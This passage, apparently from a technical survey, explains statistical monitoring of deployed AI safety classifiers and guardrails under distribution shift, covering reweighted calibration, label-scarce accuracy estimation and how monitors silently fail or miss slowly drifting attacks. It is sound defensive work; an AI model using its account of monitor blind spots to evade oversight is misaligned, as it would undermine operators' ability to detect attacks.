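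The operator may therefore gain more from a larger reference sample than from a more sophisticated test. The comparison doesn't show which test works better over long use, because every shift came after only 500 inputs. A betting test's main advantage is its limit on false alarms over months or years, and Leong did not prove such a limit for either version.

### Reweighting old calibration data

After an alarm, the operator can investigate, switch to a backup or recalibrate the monitor. Xie notes that the operator may have to suspend guarantees based on the old data until they are rebuilt for the new conditions. The most reliable way to rebuild them is to label recent inputs and recalibrate, but that takes time. *Weighted conformal prediction* is designed to reuse the old labels in the meantime.

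Ordinary conformal prediction gives each input a set of plausible labels. For every calibration case, the software calculates an error score, for example 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then sets a limit that 90% of these scores stay within. For a new prompt, the set contains each label whose error score is within the limit. If the set contains only "dangerous" or only "harmless", the system acts on that label. If it contains both or neither, the system abstains and can ask a person. As long as the data don't change, coverage, the share of new inputs whose set contains the correct label, is at least 90%.

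Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the method to inputs whose distribution has changed. They give calibration case xᵢ a weight in proportion to

w(xᵢ) = p_new(xᵢ) / p_old(xᵢ),

so that cases typical of the new traffic count for more. Consider 100 calibration prompts, 80 in English and 20 in Spanish, and new traffic that is half Spanish. Each English prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each Spanish one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Say that 4 English and 6 Spanish prompts exceed the old limit. That was 10% of the calibration data, but it is now 4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 = 17.5% of the total weight. Coverage has therefore dropped to about 82.5%, and the limit has to rise until only 10% of the weight lies above it. (The full method also gives the new input a weight, which matters little here.)

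A higher limit makes the sets larger, so the system abstains more often. The unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw², is 64 in this example, so the 100 prompts give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of aircraft wing noise. A shift in the inputs reduced coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting restored it to about 91%. Weighting worked just as well when they estimated the weights without knowing the true distributions, using a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of being new, the input's weight is q/(1 − q).

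The method assumes that the correct label for a given input hasn't changed. The calibration data must also cover every kind of input that can now occur, as *KMM-CP* (2026) spells out. If the calibration data had contained no Spanish prompts, weighting could not have corrected for their absence.

### A correction that silently did nothing

Leong applied a simplified version to the four safety classifiers, using 300 calibration prompts. The table shows coverage for the paraphrased prompts, with a target of 90%.

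| Classifier | Coverage before the shift | After, without weights | After, with weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

For three of the four, the weights made almost no difference. Leong estimated them from embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers per prompt. With so many numbers and so few prompts, the classifier could separate the calibration prompts from the new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new. Leong's program raises any weight below 0.1 to 0.1, so all 300 prompts ended up with the same weight, which is equivalent to no weighting. No error appeared, and the effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which would normally look ideal, was a sign of this failure.

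In one case, Leong showed that part of this separation wasn't caused by a shift. When harmless prompts were randomly split into "old" and "new", the classifier for Text-Moderation's embeddings still sorted its own training prompts with 94% accuracy, but it did no better than chance on prompts it hadn't trained on. Testing the old-versus-new classifier on held-out prompts would reveal this kind of overfitting.

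To fix this, Leong compressed each embedding to 32 numbers before estimating the weights. On the real jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights for both models did. Leong measured the gain in coverage only for this shift.

Another reason for caution is that all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, which the theory doesn't allow for. Leong also did not record how often the system abstained. Abstaining means returning both labels, which always includes the correct one, so a system that abstained on every prompt would have 100% coverage but be useless.

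### Monitoring and adapting together

Prinster and colleagues built a system that reweights its calibration data and tests whether the reweighting works. It runs two betting tests. The input test monitors the inputs alone, and when it detects a change, the system starts estimating weights. The main test monitors the model's errors, using the weighted data. Its wealth grows and triggers an alarm only if the weights don't correct for the shift.

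| Input test | Main test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No important change |
| Detects a shift | Quiet | A covariate shift that the weights correct |
| Detects a shift | Alarm | A covariate shift too severe to correct |
| Quiet | Alarm | A concept shift: the correct answers have changed |

The last row is a good guess, not a proof, because the input test may have missed a change in the inputs.

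In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a survey of medical costs after 500 records. The model's prediction intervals stayed as reliable as intended. The adaptive system raised no alarm, but an ordinary betting test did. With a concept shift in the same data, the main test raised an alarm after 116 records on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks the model's error rate directly, needed 537 at the same limit on false alarms. A later revision of the paper added a condition missing from the original proof, and the experiments already met it.

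The main test needs the correct answer for every input. This is realistic for medical costs, which a hospital learns eventually, but not for most prompts to a chatbot. The input test doesn't need these answers, but on its own it can't distinguish a correctable shift from a harmful one.

### Changes that adaptation can hide

A system that adapts without reporting it can hide a change that its operator would want to know about. In another experiment, Prinster and colleagues brightened photographs by increasing amounts. At a medium level, with only 40% of the photographs unaltered, the main test reacted but raised no alarm. That may be the right result for a photo classifier, but in security the shift itself can matter. If attacks rise from 1% to 5% of traffic but look like those in the calibration data, the weights may keep coverage at 90% and the main test may raise no alarm, even though the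 company faces five times as many attacks. The input test may have detected the change, so the system should report that test's result to a person as well as use it to start the reweighting.

Recalibrating on recent traffic fixed the false alarms in Leong's mixed traffic, but it carries a similar risk. If an attack caused the alarm, recalibrating would make the attack part of the new baseline.

For long use, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which replaces old data with newer data so that harmless drift doesn't cause endless alarms. Such a reference absorbs slow changes most easily, so a test can miss them. Suppose harmless prompts' scores rise by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and the operator compares 200 prompts from each week with 200 from the week before. A test at the 5% level would raise an alarm in about 5.5% of weeks, compared with 5% if there were no drift. After 50 weeks,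 the scores would have risen by one standard deviation. If they follow a normal distribution, a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless prompts would then flag about 9%.

The same test against the original reference data would almost certainly detect that change. An operator who uses a rolling reference should therefore keep the original sample too and compare new traffic with both. If only the comparison with the original raises an alarm, the traffic has probably drifted slowly, and a person can decide whether the monitor's old test results still apply.

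## Estimating a monitor's accuracy when labels are scarce

A shift test can show that the traffic has changed, but not whether the monitor now makes more mistakes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones. Blurring a digit or drawing a zigzag across it visibly changed the image but didn't consistently make the network perform worse. Moving the digit within the frame did, although people would hardly notice the difference.

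A monitor can also get worse while the data stay the same, as happens when the company in the earlier example forbids its agent from sending records to a former supplier.

Even a single kind of shift can lower or raise a classifier's error rate. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a classifier is built for data in which a quarter of cases belong to one class, which we can call "dangerous". With their settings, it misclassifies about 33% of the dangerous cases and 6% of the harmless ones, or 12.7% overall. The error rate drops to 8.7% if the dangerous share falls to 10%, and climbs to 26% if the share rises to 75%. With enough data, a test for shift would raise an alarm in both cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful only if the error rate rises by more than a tolerance the operator chooses.

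### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The operator needs labels to measure an error rate, but new traffic usually arrives without them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating accuracy from the classifier's confidence, with a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). The table shows an invented example with ten labelled prompts from the original test and ten unlabelled ones from new traffic.

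| Prompts | Confidence in each answer | Share above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 | 80% |
| Unlabelled | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.83, 0.76, 0.71, 0.68, 0.63, 0.57, 0.52 | 60% |

Suppose the classifier got eight of the ten labelled prompts right. ATC then uses a threshold that eight of the ten confidence values for those prompts exceed, such as 0.70. Six of the ten new values exceed 0.70, so the estimated accuracy on new traffic is 60%. Averaging the new confidence values would have given an estimate of 75%.

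The estimate can be correct even if the two wrong answers aren't the two below the threshold. If the classifier was wrong at 0.90 and 0.58, one wrong answer is above the threshold and one right answer, at 0.66, is below it, so they cancel out. The estimate stays correct on new traffic as long as wrong answers above the threshold and right answers below it remain equally common.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on images and text. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they adjusted the classifiers' confidence on the original data.

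| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |

ATC was better in every row, but its errors were large for new subtypes, which pose a problem similar to new kinds of attack. Its error was also fairly large for recognising toxic comments, the task closest to a safety monitor's. The balance that ATC relies on no longer holds if a classifier stays confident while making more mistakes, as the toxicity classifiers did in the noise experiment described earlier.

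Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a monitor when danger is rare. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

### Two worlds with identical inputs

No improvement to ATC could make it work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift, no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data is enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data.

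Suppose a monitor flags every prompt that contains the word "exploit". The word appeared in 200 of 1,000 prompts in testing and appears in 500 of 1,000 in new traffic. The table shows two scenarios consistent with these counts, both with a high share of dangerous prompts to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Dangerous prompts with the word | Dangerous prompts without it | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
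| Test data | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 40 | 40 |
| World A | 400 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 25 | 100 |
| World B | 480 of 500 | 120 of 500 | 120 | 20 |

In world A, a covariate shift has occurred. More people use the word, but it is as strong a sign of danger as before. In world B, a label shift has occurred. There are more attackers, and they use the word as often as attackers did in testing. The prompts are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only the prompts must give the same estimate for both. But the monitor misses almost five times as many dangerous prompts in world B as in world A.

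An operator who knows which kind of shift has occurred can reweight the old labelled data and calculate the new error rate. The proof rules out only a method that works without that knowledge, so ATC can still succeed on many real shifts.

Developers can also make their assumption explicit by simulating the changes they expect. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) added haze and blur to images of speed-limit signs, in all 25 combinations of five strengths of each. They measured a sign classifier's accuracy under each combination and sorted the combinations into three bands, with accuracy of at least 70%, from 40% to 70%, and below 40%. They trained a second network to predict the band from a single image, so that a car could drive normally, slow down or stop.

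The second network chose the right band for 92% of test images, compared with 60% for always choosing the top band. But the test was fairly easy, because versions of the same photograph with different amounts of haze could appear in both the training and the test data. Vardal and colleagues simulated only haze and blur, so the result doesn't show how well the network would handle snow or a sticker on the sign.

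### What a few labels add

A few labels can often distinguish worlds that look identical without them. Among prompts without the word "exploit", 5% are dangerous in world A and 24% in world B. Suppose the operator labels 20 of these prompts at random, then chooses world B if at least three are dangerous and world A otherwise. The operator will choose correctly about 92% of the time in world A and 89% in world B.

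Podkopaev and Ramdas turn a steady supply of labels into a test that can run for as long as the system does. From the labelled test data, they calculate an upper bound U on the old error rate. After each new label, they calculate a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since monitoring began. The test raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The bounds L_t hold at every step simultaneously, so the operator can check as often as they like. If the average error rate never exceeds the old one by more than ε, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most a chosen δ. Like the betting tests in the previous section, this test limits false alarms over its whole life, but it ignores changes that do no harm. It also needs no assumption about the kind of shift, and the labels can arrive late.

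Suppose a monitor made errors on 10% of 1,000 labelled test cases. In a simulation with that many cases, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that U was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, L_t then has to exceed 17.5%. For a single check after n labels, a simple lower bound is the measured error rate minus

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 2.5% for this bound, the operator needs about 120 labels if the new error rate is 30% and about 2,950 if it is 20%. Bounds that hold at every step tend to be wider, but the ones Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend regain some precision by adapting to how much the errors vary. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related test whose expected delay also shrinks as the harm grows.

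Averaging over the whole period delays the alarm when a monitor fails late. If the error rate is 10% for the first 900 labelled cases and then jumps to 40%, the average is still only 17.5% after another 300 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step to avoid this delay, although the guarantee then covers only the average time between false alarms.

### Combining human and machine labels

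Language models can label far more cases than people can, but they make mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. At each step, their estimate of the error rate is

η × (machine-judged error rate on unlabelled cases) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − η × (machine-judged error rate on labelled cases),

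where η determines how much weight the machine labels get. With η = 0, only the human labels count, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

Suppose a labelling model judges that a monitor was wrong in 12% of 1,000 unlabelled cases. People label another 50 cases and find 10 errors (20%), while the labelling model finds 7 (14%) in the same 50. The model's error rate is 6 points too low on these cases, so with η = 1 the corrected estimate is 12% + 20% − 14% = 18%. If the 7 errors the model found are all among the 10 that people found, this estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the 50 human labels alone. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 130 of them.

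The estimate is correct on average even if the labelling model is bad, as long as the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same traffic and η depends only on earlier data. Zhang and colleagues combine it with bounds like those above and prove the same kind of limit on false alarms, again without assumptions about the shift or the labelling model. A poor labelling model therefore delays the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds. The method chooses η from recent data, so it can reduce the weight of machine labels that don't help.

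In the experiments, each step supplied one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. One experiment gradually added noise to images. The other gave a question-answering model questions it couldn't answer correctly.

| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with human and machine labels | About step 760 | About step 500 |
| Alarm with human labels only | About step 800 | About step 530 |

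The combined method shortened the delay between crossing the limit and raising the alarm by about 20% for images and 12% for questions. Better labelling models shortened it more. With GPT-4.1, the alarm on the questions came at about step 450, and the delay was almost a third shorter than with human labels alone. A method without any human labels raised no alarm during the image experiment.

These savings are modest for 15 machine labels per step, partly because the corrected estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100% at a single step, which widens the bounds. Most of the experiments also used a loose false-alarm limit of 25% over the whole run, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm. In a separate test on questions without a harmful shift, false alarms stayed below their 15% target throughout.

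### Judging decisions that nobody may read

Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their prompts, which rules out human labels for real traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) address this problem for guardrails, which are monitors that screen prompts for attacks and harmful content. They assume the guardrail is a black box that gives only a verdict. They train a second model, the "correctness model", on labelled public data to predict from the prompt and the verdict whether the verdict is right.

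They used 13 datasets with harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary prompts. For each of three guardrails, they held out one dataset at a time from training and tested the correctness model on it to imitate a shift. The best version overall gave GPT-5.4 fixed instructions and ten examples selected by a program. Another version, for customers who don't let even a machine read their prompts, used only a "fingerprint" of each prompt, a string of 3,072 ones and zeros with noise added deliberately. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

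| Guardrail | Guardrail right | GPT-5.4 version right | Guardrail errors it caught | Fingerprint version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 82.5% | 70% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 61% | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 62% | 72.1% |

The first two columns are comparable because a correctness model that always answered "right" would be as accurate as the guardrail. By that standard, the GPT-5.4 version did well on average, but for Qwen3Guard it was more accurate than trusting every verdict on only 6 of the 13 datasets. The fingerprints added little.

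The gains also don't show that judging verdicts is better than judging prompts. A verdict is either "attack" or "harmless", so anyone who knows whether it is right also knows whether the prompt was an attack. GPT-5.4 may just be a better guardrail than the three it judged, which missed between 46% and 59% of the attacks on average.

Several of the smaller correctness models produced probabilities as well as verdicts, and the probabilities were useful for ranking guardrail decisions by reliability. With the best model for each guardrail, the system could keep the 24% to 36% of decisions ranked most reliable, with an error rate of at most 10%, and send the rest to a slower check. But Faulkner and colleagues found these cut-offs using the test labels, so an operator with no labels from their own traffic wouldn't know where to set them.

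The probabilities were much less useful as estimates of overall accuracy. Even for the best pairing, they differed from the actual share of correct decisions by about 21 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend CorrectGuard for ranking decisions but not for measuring how well a guardrail works. They tested only guardrails with public weights, as stand-ins for commercial ones.

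### Chest X-rays before and after COVID-19

A hospital study gives operators reasons to run shift tests as well as track accuracy, even where labels arrive regularly. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) analysed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier checked each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches suddenly became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

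The classifier's average AUROC hardly moved, but a maximum mean discrepancy test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change and, later, the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The test compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones and could not run until enough patients had come in.

Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by replacing some of the images in a sample with images from one group of patients. AUROC stayed fairly stable in most of these shifts too, whether they changed the patients' age, sex or hospital. The shift test's sensitivity varied widely. With 4,000 images in each sample, it detected the change when 5% of the images were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65, 30% had to be replaced. The younger group was rarer to begin with, which may explain part of the difference, but rarity didn't explain the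 results for other groups.

Sample size mattered as much. When the researchers increased the share of men, the test with 4,000 images detected the change once they had replaced 40% of the sample, but the test with 500 images didn't detect it even when they had replaced 50%. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

The pandemic may have harmed the classifier even though its AUROC stayed stable. That AUROC is an average over 14 findings and doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can hide a decline in one finding or a change in the number of alarms. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospitals, the combined scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more but were noisy. The labels also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and a change in patients or reports could affect that program.

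Kore and colleagues recommend using shift tests to decide when to collect new labels. They also warn that a labelled sample can become unrepresentative. Suppose a hospital's classifier is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital labels cases from 90 men and 10 women each month. The measured error rate is 6.5%. If the patient population changes to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.5%, but the hospital will keep measuring 6.5% until it changes the proportion of men and women in the sample.

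### How many dangerous cases an operator needs

For a safety monitor, the error that matters most is usually a missed danger. Only dangerous cases provide evidence about recall, so the number of harmless cases with labels makes no difference. To distinguish a recall of p₀ from a lower recall p₁, an operator needs roughly

n = ( 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₀ − p₁)²

labelled dangerous cases. The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of noticing the drop or 1.28 for a 90% chance. With p₀ = 90% and p₁ = 80%, the result is about 70 cases for an 80% chance and about 100 for a 90% chance.

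This applies to a single check and assumes that the true original recall was 90%. If developers measured it on 100 dangerous cases, the true figure could plausibly have been from 83% to 94%, so part of an apparent drop may come from error in the original measurement.

An operator who labels randomly chosen traffic has to read many harmless cases to find seventy harmful ones. The last column assumes that one reviewer can label 500 cases a day.

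| Dangerous cases | Cases to label for about 70 dangerous ones | Reviewer's working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 7,000 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70,000 | 140 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 700,000 | 1,400 |

Using a model to label cases doesn't remove the need for many human labels, because people still have to check the model's accuracy. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 50 human-labelled cases has a 99.5% chance of containing no dangerous cases. We can use such a sample to estimate how often the labelling model mistakes harmless cases for dangerous ones, but not how often it misses dangerous ones.

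Operators can find dangerous cases faster by reading the cases that a second monitor flags or that score just below the first monitor's threshold. But this sample leaves out dangerous cases that both monitors rate as clearly safe, so it will probably overstate the first monitor's recall. Planted attacks can supply 70 dangerous cases in an afternoon, but only of kinds that someone already knows about.

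For everything else, the operator has to wait. A service that receives one dangerous request a day needs ten weeks to collect 70 of them, even if someone eventually recognises every one. By then, a monitor whose recall has fallen from 90% to 80% will have missed about 14 of them instead of about 7.
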